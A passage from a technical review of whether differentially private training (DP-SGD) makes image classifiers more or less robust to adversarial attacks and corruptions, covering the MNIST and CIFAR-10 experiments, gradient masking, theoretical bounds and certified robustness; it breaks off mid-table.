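after t steps, where the constant depends on the starting weights. To halve the distance, training has to square the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. They call this prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to suffer from it as well, which they haven't proved. The harm depends on the constant. If it is 0.5 and the step size is 1, the boundary is already within about 0.07 of the best position after a thousand steps, and the network has 93% of the greatest possible margin.

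Newer theorems have relaxed some of these limits but not the main ones. The 2024 and 2025 proofs require only finite, not endless, training, and Min and Vidal's covers a new kind of neuron, but both still assume two layers and perpendicular clusters. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) studies networks that learn from a robust teacher network and also assumes two layers and perpendicular features. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) looks for cluster structure in the features of pretrained networks, where such structure is more plausible than in raw pixels. None of these theorems covers DP-SGD, which changes the gradients.

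The cluster theorems also concern l2 attacks, and they explain little about common corruptions. In the example with d = 10,000 and k = 100, the averaging network's boundary is 10 away from each centre. By the formula for random noise, the network reaches an error rate of 1% only when the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.3 per value, over four times the typical size of the values. Real networks fail under far milder noise. Fog and blur change a picture in particular directions, and none of these proofs addresses whether those directions line up with the ones that training averages.

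## Experiments on privately trained networks

The theorems about implicit bias concern plain gradients. DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient if it is too long and adds noise to the sum, so it may reach different weights from SGD. Whether those weights are more fragile has to be measured. The usual experiment is to train the same network design once with each method, then test both networks on attacked or corrupted images.

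### LeNet on handwritten digits

In 2020 Tursynbek and colleagues did this on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network. They used C = 1 and σ = 1.3, and they estimate that this gives a privacy budget ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Test | SGD | DP-SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.14% | 96.53% | 2.61 points |
| PGD, 40 steps, r = 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% | 19.55 points |
| PGD, 40 steps, r = 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% | 5.79 points |
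| PGD, 40 steps, r = 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% | 0.77 points |
| Average of 31 corruptions | 90.72% | 74.73% | 15.99 points |

The difference shrinks at the two larger radii because both networks have little accuracy left. At r = 0.1, the private network's lower clean accuracy explains only a little of the difference. Of the digits that each network classified correctly before the attack, the SGD network still classified 81% correctly under attack, and the private network 63%. Increasing the attack from 30 steps to 40 changed each network's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, so the attack had nearly converged at that radius.

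Tursynbek and colleagues trained both networks for 50 passes through the data. DP-SGD learns more slowly than SGD, so some of the difference between the networks could come from unfinished training. A fairer control would be an SGD network stopped when its clean accuracy reached 96.5%.

They also estimated how far each digit lies from the nearest wrong answer. If z_y is the score of the correct label and z_k that of another label, and the scores are roughly linear near the picture, the l2 distance to the boundary between the two labels is

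|z_y − z_k| / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₂

and the estimate is the smallest value over all k. Private training reduced the average from 1.965 to 1.654, or by 16%. The average l-infinity distance fell by 15%.

These distances assume a nearly flat boundary, and the private network's was probably less flat. For 100 test digits, Tursynbek and colleagues computed the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the picture, which measure how fast the gradient changes as the picture changes. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these derivatives was about a hundred times larger for the private network. Earlier work had found that robust networks tend to have low curvature, so this result is indirect evidence that agrees with the attack results.

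For CIFAR-10 they pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100 and then trained only the three fully connected layers, with C = 3 and σ = 1. Clean accuracy was 81.3% with SGD and 70.1% with DP-SGD. They considered this gap too large to usefully compare the networks under attack or corruption, so they measured only distance and curvature. The average distance fell by about 11%, and the largest eigenvalue was again higher. But a network that makes more mistakes is likely to have lower confidence in its correct answers, which shortens the distances. The CIFAR-10 result therefore adds little to the result on digits.

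### Why brightness did so much damage

The corruption test used all 31 candidates from which Mu and Gilmer had chosen the 15 in MNIST-C. The private network did worse on every one, but by very different amounts:

| Corruption | SGD | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.09% | 96.52% |
| Shot noise | 98.06% | 95.09% |
| Impulse noise | 95.34% | 89.43% |
| Motion blur | 95.91% | 85.91% |
| Contrast | 95.57% | 71.66% |
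| Snow | 96.33% | 58.22% |
| Frost | 94.05% | 30.58% |
| Brightness | 96.71% | 27.62% |
| Fog | 91.59% | 27.02% |

Brightness, fog and frost account for 40% of the total difference. Without them, the average difference falls from 16 points to 10.7, which is still four times the difference on clean digits.

Tursynbek and colleagues point out that these three corruptions look alike. All three brighten the background, which is black in ordinary MNIST pictures. A possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that a filter's response to an evenly bright patch depends on the sum of its weights. Training on black backgrounds does little to constrain that sum, so the noise in DP-SGD can push it up or down without being corrected. If this is right, private training may do less harm on photographs, where backgrounds already vary in brightness.

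Networks trained on noisy or adversarial images also lost accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, but they became more robust to noise, whereas the private network showed no improvement on noisy digits.

Using less privacy noise helped only slightly. Average accuracy on corrupted digits was 73.52% at σ = 1.5, 74.73% at σ = 1.3 and 77.42% at σ = 0.7. Nearly halving the noise, from σ = 1.3 to 0.7, recovered 2.7 of the 16 points. Either a small amount of noise causes most of the loss, or clipping and slower learning also contribute. A network trained with clipping and no noise would have helped to separate these causes, but the corruption test didn't include one.

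### Robustness that was only gradient masking

Tursynbek and colleagues found that raising the clipping bound C at first made the network easier to fool with FGSM, the single-step attack. From about C = 3, however, accuracy levelled off as the attack grew stronger, and it did so at a higher level for larger C. They concluded that private training can sometimes improve robustness, perhaps because the noise helps training escape poor solutions. But accuracy would also level off if the network's gradients had become useless to the attacker.

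Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, checked this with attacks that rely on gradients in different ways. They trained a smaller LeNet and a custom convolutional network on MNIST, with σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10. They attacked the networks with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the boundary attack, and also tried adversarial examples made for one network on the others. Each test used 1,000 digits that the network under attack had classified correctly, so a private network's extra errors on clean digits couldn't count as successful attacks.

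On the custom network with C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3, PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every digit. The boundary attack, which needs only the network's predictions, did not have this problem. The table shows how often it succeeded within two l2 radii.

| Training | LeNet, r = 1 | LeNet, r = 2 | Custom, r = 1 | Custom, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
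| C = 1, no noise | 38.0% | 71.3% | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| C = 1, σ = 3 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| C = 10, no noise | 41.2% | 77.9% | 17.0% | 71.7% |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| C = 10, σ = 2 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

The boundary attack fooled the custom network with C = 10 and σ = 2 on 98.3% of digits at r = 1, compared with 19.1% for the SGD network, although the custom network had seemed to withstand PGD. That apparent robustness was due to gradient masking, which left PGD with either no gradient to follow or highly unstable directions. In the first fully connected layer, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 in the SGD networks and from −200 to 200 in the private custom networks. More of the private networks' gradients were also exactly zero, and in the custom design this share rose with C.

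Boenisch and colleagues then chose settings that would produce masking on purpose, with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7. These networks misled even the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had defeated an earlier masking defence. The attack needed alterations of size 1.34 to 1.82, against 1.20 for the SGD network, and for one private network several of its adversarial examples were completely black. The boundary attack still succeeded on 81% to 95% of digits at r = 1. Anyone who tests a private network should therefore include an attack that uses no gradients. (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a rise from 19% to 95% as the success rate of membership inference, an attack that tells whether an example was in the training set. The figures appear to be the boundary attack's.)

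Masking would make a network look more robust, so it doesn't explain the original result at C = 1, where the private LeNet looked less robust. The smaller LeNet with the same C and σ was also easier to fool than the SGD network in two of the newer tests. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed alterations of size 1.06 instead of 1.21, and the boundary attack succeeded more often at r = 1. At r = 2, the boundary attack succeeded slightly less often than on the SGD network.

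### How clipping and noise contribute

The size of the noise makes the harm at large C less mysterious. In one step of DP-SGD, the noise moves each weight by a random amount with standard deviation

η · σ · C / m

where η is the learning rate and m is the batch size. Boenisch and colleagues used η = 0.05 and m = 250. With C = 1 and σ = 1.3, a typical move is 0.00026. With C = 10 and σ = 2, it is 0.004. Fifty passes through 60,000 digits take 12,000 steps, and independent random moves add up in proportion to the square root of their number, here about 110. If the gradients did nothing to correct it, the noise would shift a weight by about 0.03 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. Weights in a layer with 100 inputs usually start at around 0.1, so in the second case noise could easily dominate.

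The clipping norm C does not affect the privacy guarantee. The custom networks with noise multiplier σ = 1.3 all had the same guarantee, yet raising C from 1 to 10 raised the boundary attack's success at r = 1 from 21.6% to 86.9%. Most of the vulnerability at C = 10 therefore came from a poor choice of C rather than from privacy. A smaller learning rate could have offset the larger C, but Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed.

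The custom network with C = 1 resisted some attacks better than its SGD counterpart. At σ = 1.3, the boundary attack succeeded on 70.9% of digits at r = 2, compared with 83.2% for SGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed alterations of 1.37 instead of 1.20. The private network was also more resistant to PGD. At r = 1, however, the private network was slightly easier to fool.

Clipping seems to have produced this advantage, and noise reduced it. At C = 1, the required Carlini–Wagner alteration was 1.41 with clipping alone and 1.24 with noise added at σ = 3. On LeNet at the same C, clipping alone lowered it from 1.21 to 1.11, and noise at σ = 3 lowered it further to 1.01. Tursynbek and colleagues had also found that stronger clipping made their LeNet more vulnerable to FGSM, but they kept the noise fixed, so a smaller C also reduced the signal relative to the noise.

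I am less confident about clipping than these numbers alone would justify. A bound of 10 should interfere with training far less than a bound of 1, yet without noise the two gave almost the same Carlini–Wagner results: 1.38 and 1.41 for the custom network, and 1.12 and 1.11 for LeNet. Both differed much more from the SGD results than from each other.

Part of the apparent effect of clipping may therefore come from chance variation between training runs or from differences in the software used for the two methods. Boenisch and colleagues report one figure per setting, so their tables don't show how much the results vary between runs.

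In their transfer tests, adversarial examples made for SGD networks fooled private networks more often than examples made for private networks fooled SGD networks. Examples made for private networks with C = 1 or 3 fooled other private networks more often still. Each private run draws its own noise, so noise alone can't easily explain a weakness that several runs share. Clipping, slower learning or the data are more likely causes.

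### The learning rate matters more than privacy

*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) makes the strongest case against a general conflict between privacy and robustness. Bu and Zhang froze SimCLRv2, a large network already pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10, once with differential privacy (ε = 2) and once without. The two versions therefore differed only in that layer.

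Bu and Zhang scaled every picture's gradient to length 1, which is what clipping does when C is very small, apart from a constant. The private step then becomes

θ ← θ − (η/m) · (g₁/‖g₁‖₂ + … + gₘ/‖gₘ‖₂ + noise of size σ)

With ordinary clipping and a small clipping bound C, the same formula holds with ηC in place of η. Doubling C then has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η, so only one of them needs tuning. The table shows some of the results under 20 steps of PGD at r = 2/255.

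| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| DP-SGD | 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% |
| DP-SGD | 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% |
| DP-SGD | 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% |
| SGD | 1/16 | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| SGD | 1/4 | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| SGD | 1/2 | 94.60% | 55.87% |
| SGD | 2 | 94.21% | 41.75% |

Changing the learning rate moved robust accuracy by 54 points with DP-SGD and by 38 points with SGD. At the best settings, robust accuracy was similar, at 81.03% with DP-SGD and 79.57% with SGD. The private network was almost five points less accurate on clean images, so it kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack.

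However, engineers usually choose the learning rate with the best clean accuracy, which in this table is 1/2 for both methods. At that rate, the private network has less than half the robust accuracy of the SGD network. Lowering the private network's learning rate to 1/16 would raise its robust accuracy from 26.97% to 78.87% and reduce its clean accuracy by less than one point. Earlier comparisons that fixed the learning rate could have produced almost any result, depending on the value used.

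At larger radii, the private network scored higher than the SGD network. With settings that Bu and Zhang had selected for robustness at 2/255, the private network scored 68.85% at r = 4/255 and the SGD network scored 53.56%. At 8/255, the networks scored 39.63% and 8.14%, respectively. Bu and Zhang didn't select new settings for the larger radii, so these leads may partly reflect how well the 2/255 settings happened to carry over.

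The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD), and APGD, the version of PGD included in AutoAttack. All four need gradients, so gradient masking could weaken them. Masking is less likely here than in the MNIST experiments, though, because both networks pass gradients through the same frozen layers. PGD also did slightly better than FGSM, and the private network's accuracy fell to 1.20% at r = 16/255, as expected when gradients are usable. The step size listed for PGD, 0.1, looks far too large for such small radii if it is on a scale from 0 to 1. But APGD, which sets its step size automatically, gave the same accuracies at r = 4/255.

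Another comparison suggests that noise reduces robustness and clipping can increase it. Using settings from earlier work that aimed at clean accuracy, Bu and Zhang measured robust accuracies at 2/255 of 33.21% for ε = 2, 57.80% for ε = 4 and 68.90% for ε = 8, compared with 59.56% for SGD. The private networks became more robust as the noise decreased, and the one with the least noise was more robust than the SGD network.

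Private training is no substitute for adversarial training. When Bu and Zhang trained the last layer on adversarial examples, robust accuracy at 2/255 rose to 89.07% without privacy and to 83.83% with privacy at ε = 2. At 4/255, it was 83.07% without privacy and 75.56% with it. Privacy did lower robust accuracy when both networks were trained this way.

### Other datasets and fully trained networks

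Bu and Zhang's results on other data are mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a private convolutional network with ε = 2 had 67.13% accuracy under APGD at r = 4/255, against 53.41% for SGD. The private network's lead was much smaller under plain PGD, a weaker attack, which left the SGD network at 64.44%. On MNIST digits at 16/255, the private network with ε = 2 had 77.67% accuracy and the one with ε = 8 had 85.82%, against 82.06% for SGD.

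The digit results are much milder than those of Tursynbek and colleagues, partly because the radius is smaller, 0.063 instead of 0.1. The private network was also better trained, with 98.01% clean accuracy under a stricter privacy budget. Careful tuning probably removes a good part of the harm seen in 2020.

The frozen features matter as well. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of a ResNet-18 to recognise smiling. Under an l-infinity attack with r = 2/255, accuracy was 1.26% for the private network with ε = 2 and 1.19% for the ordinary one. This attack defeats both networks, so it can't show a difference in robustness, though Bu and Zhang describe the private networks as almost as robust as ordinary ones. Under a weaker l2 APGD attack with r = 0.25, the ordinary network had 66.13% accuracy and the private ones between 46.25% and 56.69%. The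 private networks' clean accuracy was also 3 to 12 points lower, which explains only part of that difference. Bu and Zhang hadn't tuned these networks carefully for robustness.

Their tables, like those in the two earlier studies, give one figure per setting. A lead of one or two points could easily disappear in a second training run, but the drop from 81% to 27% across learning rates is too large and too regular to disappear that way.

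### A newer theory of the noise

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical reason to expect harm. They prove an upper bound on the loss under attack of a small convolutional network trained on artificial data, where one part of each input carries a feature of the class and the other part is noise. One term in the bound grows with the size of the privacy noise and with √T, where T is the number of training steps. This term reflects the same random walk as the calculation above. Noise builds up in the weights and makes the network respond to patterns unrelated to the class, which an attacker can supply.

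Xu and Chen's upper bound on the loss under attack can grow without the true loss growing. They prove no matching lower bound, and they give no bound for SGD to compare it with. Their simulation on artificial data is more direct evidence, since the loss under PGD rose for some of the classes and groups when they increased the noise.

Xu and Chen also trained private networks on real images with ε = 3 and attacked them at r = 4/255. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop may not be due to private training, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network also loses nearly all its accuracy under attack, and they report no SGD network for comparison. They give no SGD comparison either for a test in which they shrank the digits by adding a border. With a border ratio of 75%, the private network classified 86% of clean digits correctly but only 1% under attack.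 An SGD network might do just as badly, because a smaller digit leaves the attacker with more background to alter.

### What has changed since 2020

Private image classifiers are now far more accurate than the ones in most of these experiments. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) started from a Wide ResNet with 50.8% validation accuracy at ε = 8. The original design used batch normalisation, which mixes information across a batch, making it impossible to bound one image's influence. Replacing it with group normalisation, which treats each image separately, raised accuracy to 66.3%. Using batches of 4,096 images raised it to 70.0%, and rescaling the weights brought it to 71.2%. Training on several altered copies of each image and averaging the weights over time helped raise accuracy to 79.7%.

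Pretraining on public data made a larger difference. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network of 947 million weights, pretrained on four billion web pictures, and fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. It reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, 1.4 points below the same network fine-tuned without privacy, and 86.8% at ε = 1. On chest X-rays they measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a picture with a condition above one without it. The AUC was 89.24% with privacy and 89.97% without.

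Public features can help even when the private pictures look quite different from the public ones. In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model whose accuracy was close to chance on tumour slides and on one set of satellite photographs. On both, private training on top of its features still beat private training from scratch, and training only a final linear layer worked better than fine-tuning every weight. Bu and Zhang also found private networks most robust in this setting. Xu and Chen found limits to the benefit of public features. When they rotated the private pictures by 67.5 degrees relative to the public ones, the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 37%, though they give no figure for fine-tuning without privacy.

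Progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't always carry over to sensitive data. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques behind the CIFAR-10 gains had mixed effects on chest X-rays and retinal photographs. One pretrained network reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but its AUC on the retinal photographs was 71.00%, where guessing gives 50%.

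These advances allow a better robustness experiment, because unequal accuracy no longer distorts the comparison when private and ordinary networks differ by only a point or two on clean pictures, as in the ImageNet case. Researchers can also add defences to private training. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) adds randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, giving a provable l2 radius. At ε = 3, its method gave better robustness guarantees than private training without such a defence on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

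Researchers have studied corruptions much less than attacks. Of the three main comparisons, only that of Tursynbek and colleagues includes corruptions, and it uses MNIST's small digits on black backgrounds. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) studies both privacy and robustness to shifted images, but it applies the privacy guarantee to updates made while the network is in use, not to its original training. A direct test would compare a privately trained ImageNet network with its non-private counterpart on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. This would require no attack or retraining, and because these benchmarks use photographs, it would show whether the collapse under brightness and fog is specific to MNIST.

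## What the privacy guarantee implies about changed inputs

The measured robustness of DP-SGD depends on the clipping bound, the learning rate and the data, but the consequences of the privacy guarantee hold for any private training method, whatever those settings are. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *What You See is What You Get* that the guarantee limits how differently a network can behave on its training pictures and on new ones, and that this limit also covers attacked and corrupted pictures.

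### A limit on the gap between training and test

Let φ be any measurement of a trained network on one labelled picture, with a result between 0 and 1. For example, φ could be 1 if the network misclassifies the picture and 0 if it doesn't. It could equally record whether the network misclassifies a foggy copy, or a copy that PGD has altered using that network's own weights. If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then

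| average φ on training pictures − average φ on new pictures | ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The proof has two steps. Take any set S of possible trained models, and let p and p′ be the probabilities that training on two neighbouring datasets produces a model in S. The definition of differential privacy applies to S and, with the datasets exchanged, to all the models outside S:

p ≤ e^ε · p′ + δ
1 − p′ ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ

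Adding the two lines and solving for p − p′ gives the bound. The second step replaces one training picture with a fresh one, so a network trained on the new set has not trained on the old picture. The two training sets are neighbours, so the average of φ on the old picture can change by no more than the bound.

With δ near zero, the limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3. Suppose a training method gives an average robust accuracy of 60% on the training pictures. Its average on new pictures must be at least 55% at ε = 0.1, but could be zero at ε = 3. An older bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, exceeds 1 at ε = 0.7 and so gives no information there.

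Kulynych and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if they are the same size and differ in one example. If neighbours are instead defined by adding or removing one example, replacing an example takes two changes and uses 2ε, so the limit at ε = 1 rises from 0.46 to 0.76. The averages also run over random training sets and training runs, so a single network can have a larger gap.

The result matters most for adversarial training, where this gap can be very large, as it was for Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Kulynych and colleagues reduced such gaps by adding noise to the gradients during adversarial training, but their version of the method was too informal to guarantee privacy.

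A small gap is compatible with any level of robustness. A training procedure that ignores the private pictures and always returns the same public network is perfectly private, with ε = 0, and its expected gap is zero. That network could be an ordinary one with no robust accuracy, or an adversarially trained one that keeps most of its accuracy under attack. The privacy guarantee alone therefore implies neither robustness nor fragility. Predicting whether DP-SGD tends to make networks more or less robust requires an analysis of its clipping and noise.

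### Clipping in a linear model

Bu and Zhang did this for a linear classifier with two equally common classes. Each of the d input values averages a in the positive class and −a in the negative class. The values have standard deviation s in the negative class and Ks in the positive class, with K > 1, so the positive class is more scattered. The classifier answers "positive" if

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d + b > 0

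Training adjusts only the intercept b, which moves the boundary towards one class or the other.

The boundary with the best clean accuracy lies close to the compact negative class, because the positive class is more spread out. An attacker with an l-infinity radius r can shift the sum by dr in either direction. This causes the most errors among negative examples, which are concentrated near the boundary. The best boundary under attack therefore lies further from them, and the distance grows with r.

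With d = 2, a = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4, the best intercept is 1.09 for clean data and 0.83 for attacks with r = 0.2. Moving from the first to the second lowers the error under attack from 2.3% to 1.0% and raises the clean error from 0.19% to 0.31%.

Clipping can allow such a move. Positive examples push b up, negative examples push it down, and badly classified examples push hardest. At the robust boundary, more positive examples than negative ones are badly classified, so ordinary gradient descent moves the boundary back towards the negative class. If C is so small that clipping shortens every gradient to length C, all examples push equally hard, the pushes from the two classes cancel, and the boundary can stay where it is.

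This argument doesn't explain why private training would reach the robust boundary. If clipping shortens every gradient to the same length, the gradients from the classes cancel wherever the boundary lies. The evidence that training does move there comes from a simulation with 10,000 examples and ε = 15, in which private training settled on an intercept close to the best possible for r = 0.075. Bu and Zhang also proved that every intercept below the one with the best clean accuracy is optimal for some radius. Under a further condition on the data, if the private intercept lies between the clean and robust optima, any intercept with better clean accuracy is less robust.

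The argument also sets the privacy noise to zero, on the grounds that noise doesn't change the average gradient. The input weights are all fixed at 1, so the classifier can't learn new fragile directions, which are what make trained networks fragile in the theorems about implicit bias. The model shows how clipping could help, but it omits the part of the network where noise would do harm.

### Noise in a two-layer network

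Xu and Chen did include the noise. In their model, each input has two patches of d values. One patch contains a feature of the class, a fixed vector of length u, and the other contains random data noise with standard deviation s. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. Their bound on the loss under attack is the sum of four terms, given here for one group of examples that share a feature:

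| Term | Size, up to constants |
|---|---|
| What remains of the starting loss L₀ | L₀ · exp(−κqu²T/h) |
| Error from having only n training examples | 1/(κq√n) |
| Error from the privacy noise | hτ/(κqu) |
| Error from the attack | (TC/h + √(Td)·τ/h + √d·s₀) · r · d^(1−1/p) |

Here q is the group's share of the training set, T is the number of steps, h is the number of neurons per class, and τ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each weight's averaged gradient. The starting weights have standard deviation s₀. The clipping factor κ = C/(u + s√d) is small when clipping shortens the gradients a lot. The last factor is √d for an l2 attack (p = 2) and d for an l-infinity attack.

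The first three terms bound the clean loss. The third depends on u/τ, which Xu and Chen call the feature-to-noise ratio. Privacy noise does the most damage to groups with a weak feature or few examples, and clipping adds to the damage when a group's gradients are large.

Only the fourth term contains the attacker's radius. The first part of that term, TC/h, is how far the weights could move if every clipped gradient pointed the same way. The second part is the length of the random walk that the privacy noise produces, and the third part comes from the random starting weights.

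The random walk leaves useless features in the weights and also lengthens the weight vectors, so the same alteration changes each neuron's input more. Xu and Chen give this lengthening as a second reason for fragility, but it is incomplete, because doubling all the trained weights in this network doubles both class scores and leaves every answer unchanged. To make the network more fragile, the noise has to enlarge the useless part of the weights relative to the useful part.

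We can compare the parts of the fourth term using Boenisch and colleagues' MNIST settings of C = 1, σ = 1.3, batches of 250 and 12,000 steps, which give τ = 0.0052. For a 784-pixel digit, √(Td)·τ is about 16, while TC is 12,000. Unless the hidden constants differ enormously, the noise contributes very little to this bound. Most of the bound comes from how far gradients can move the weights, which they also do in ordinary training.

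A larger upper bound doesn't prove harm, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the average clean loss, with a term that grows with the square of τ/u. The loss under attack can't be lower than the clean loss, so this bound also applies to it. But the bound shows only that noise reduces accuracy, not whether attacks increase the loss more in a private network than in a non-private one.

The learning rate appears in the theorem only in a condition that caps it, although it mattered more than any other setting in Bu and Zhang's experiments. Their test with shrunken digits is also inconclusive because it included no ordinary network for comparison.

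### Theories in which noise helps

Noise can also improve a network. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-patch model with one feature, whose sign is positive in one class and negative in the other. It compares ordinary gradient descent with a version that adds noise at every step but doesn't clip gradients. The network's neurons respond very weakly to small inputs and normally to inputs above a threshold.

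If the feature is weak enough compared with the data noise, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise in each training example and hardly learns the feature. The training loss goes to zero, but the test error stays at 11% or more. In the private version, the random walk carries some neurons past the threshold, and they then learn the feature quickly. If private training stops early, the test error is at most 1%.

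Both theorems apply only when the feature is too weak for ordinary training but strong enough for private training. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 values per patch, both methods were almost perfect when the data noise was low. At the highest noise level, private training reached 95% accuracy and ordinary training 75%.

Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, reached a less favourable conclusion with almost the same data. Let R be the length of the feature divided by the length of the data noise. Private training learns the feature if, ignoring constants and logarithms,

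R · n · ε ≥ 1 and R^q · n ≥ 1

where q > 2 here describes the shape of the activation function. The first condition is the extra price of privacy. It is the stricter of the two only when ε is below R^(q−1), which is 0.04 for R = 0.2 and q = 3. At the budgets that engineers usually accept, the extra condition may therefore matter little. Ding and colleagues also proved that, above a minimum budget, private training memorises data noise whenever ordinary training does. The activation function may explain the disagreement with Shi and colleagues, since theirs has a threshold that noise can help neurons to cross.

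Memorising can be useful, because a badly written 7 may contain patterns that help with other unusual 7s. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives each class its own pattern of data noise, so that memorising some of that noise is useful. In their analysis, clipping and privacy noise both suppress this learning, and the error on rare examples is significantly larger than the overall error.

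All three papers analyse errors on unaltered inputs. If a network has memorised less noise, an attacker may have fewer useless patterns to exploit. This would be the opposite of the effect Xu and Chen describe, but none of the three papers proves it.

### Noise on the pixels

Differential privacy can certify robustness directly if we change what counts as a record. In the usual setting, the database is the training set and each picture is one record. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, instead treated a single test picture as the database and its colour values as the records. Neighbours are any two pictures within a distance r of each other. The randomised procedure is classification instead of training, and it adds noise to the picture or to an early layer of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues call the method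 PixelDP.

Write A_k(x) for the score of category k, between 0 and 1, averaged over the noise. The guarantee implies that for every alteration v within r

A_k(x) ≤ e^ε · A_k(x + v) + δ

and the same holds with x and x + v exchanged. Suppose the leading category has an average score P and its closest rival has Q. Under attack, the leader's score can't fall below (P − δ)/e^ε, and the rival's can't rise above e^ε · Q + δ. The answer is therefore safe from every attack within r if

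P > e^(2ε) · Q + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every colour value gives the guarantee for an l2 radius of

r = s · ε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

as long as ε is at most 1. With P = 0.8, Q = 0.15 and s = 0.5, we can choose ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side of the test is then 0.76, so the picture passes, and the certified radius is 0.14. Other values of ε and δ hardly improve on this.

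Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so PixelDP estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of the input and allows for the sampling error. A few hundred copies are usually enough. The certificate can fail only with a small probability that the user chooses, and a stronger attack can't invalidate it.

The method was the first to certify a network as large as Google's Inception on ImageNet. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it certified about 60% of test pictures as correctly classified at an l2 radius of 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. This radius is so small that a change of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each colour value by less than half a brightness step. Lecuyer and colleagues found their l-infinity certificates too weak to be practical.

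Later work obtained larger radii from the same noise. *Augment then Smooth* uses a formula for randomised smoothing that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If P and Q are now the two leading categories' shares of the vote among noisy copies, the answer is safe within

r = (s/2) · [Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(Q)]

For the same numbers this gives 0.47, more than three times the PixelDP radius. With only two categories, Cohen and colleagues' radius reduces to s · Φ⁻¹(P), the same distance to the nearest error as in the flat-boundary formula for random noise. That formula estimates how close the network's own errors are, whereas their radius is a guarantee for the vote.

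PixelDP gives a smaller radius because it describes the noise with a single pair of ε and δ. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. The test uses the best ε for the leader and the best ε for the rival, which may differ. For Gaussian noise, this gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

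Lecuyer and colleagues point out that this use of differential privacy is separate from protecting the training set. A PixelDP network may reveal whose photographs it was trained on, and a network trained with DP-SGD has no certified radius.

### Both guarantees at once

An engineer who wants guarantees of both privacy and robustness can train a network with DP-SGD, then classify each test picture by taking the network's most common prediction across noisy copies of it. This second step uses no further private data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But it is reliable only if the network is accurate on noisy pictures, which normally requires training on them.

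Training on several noisy copies of each picture could expose more about it. DP-CERT, the method in *Augment then Smooth*, avoids this by averaging the gradients of a picture and its copies before clipping. The picture's total contribution to a step still has length at most C, so the copies use no extra privacy budget.

The table shows certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the vote is correct and has a certified l2 radius of at least 0.25. The private networks have ε = 3, and the noise in the vote has standard deviation 0.25. The CIFAR-10 networks started from a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

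| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% | 94.79% |
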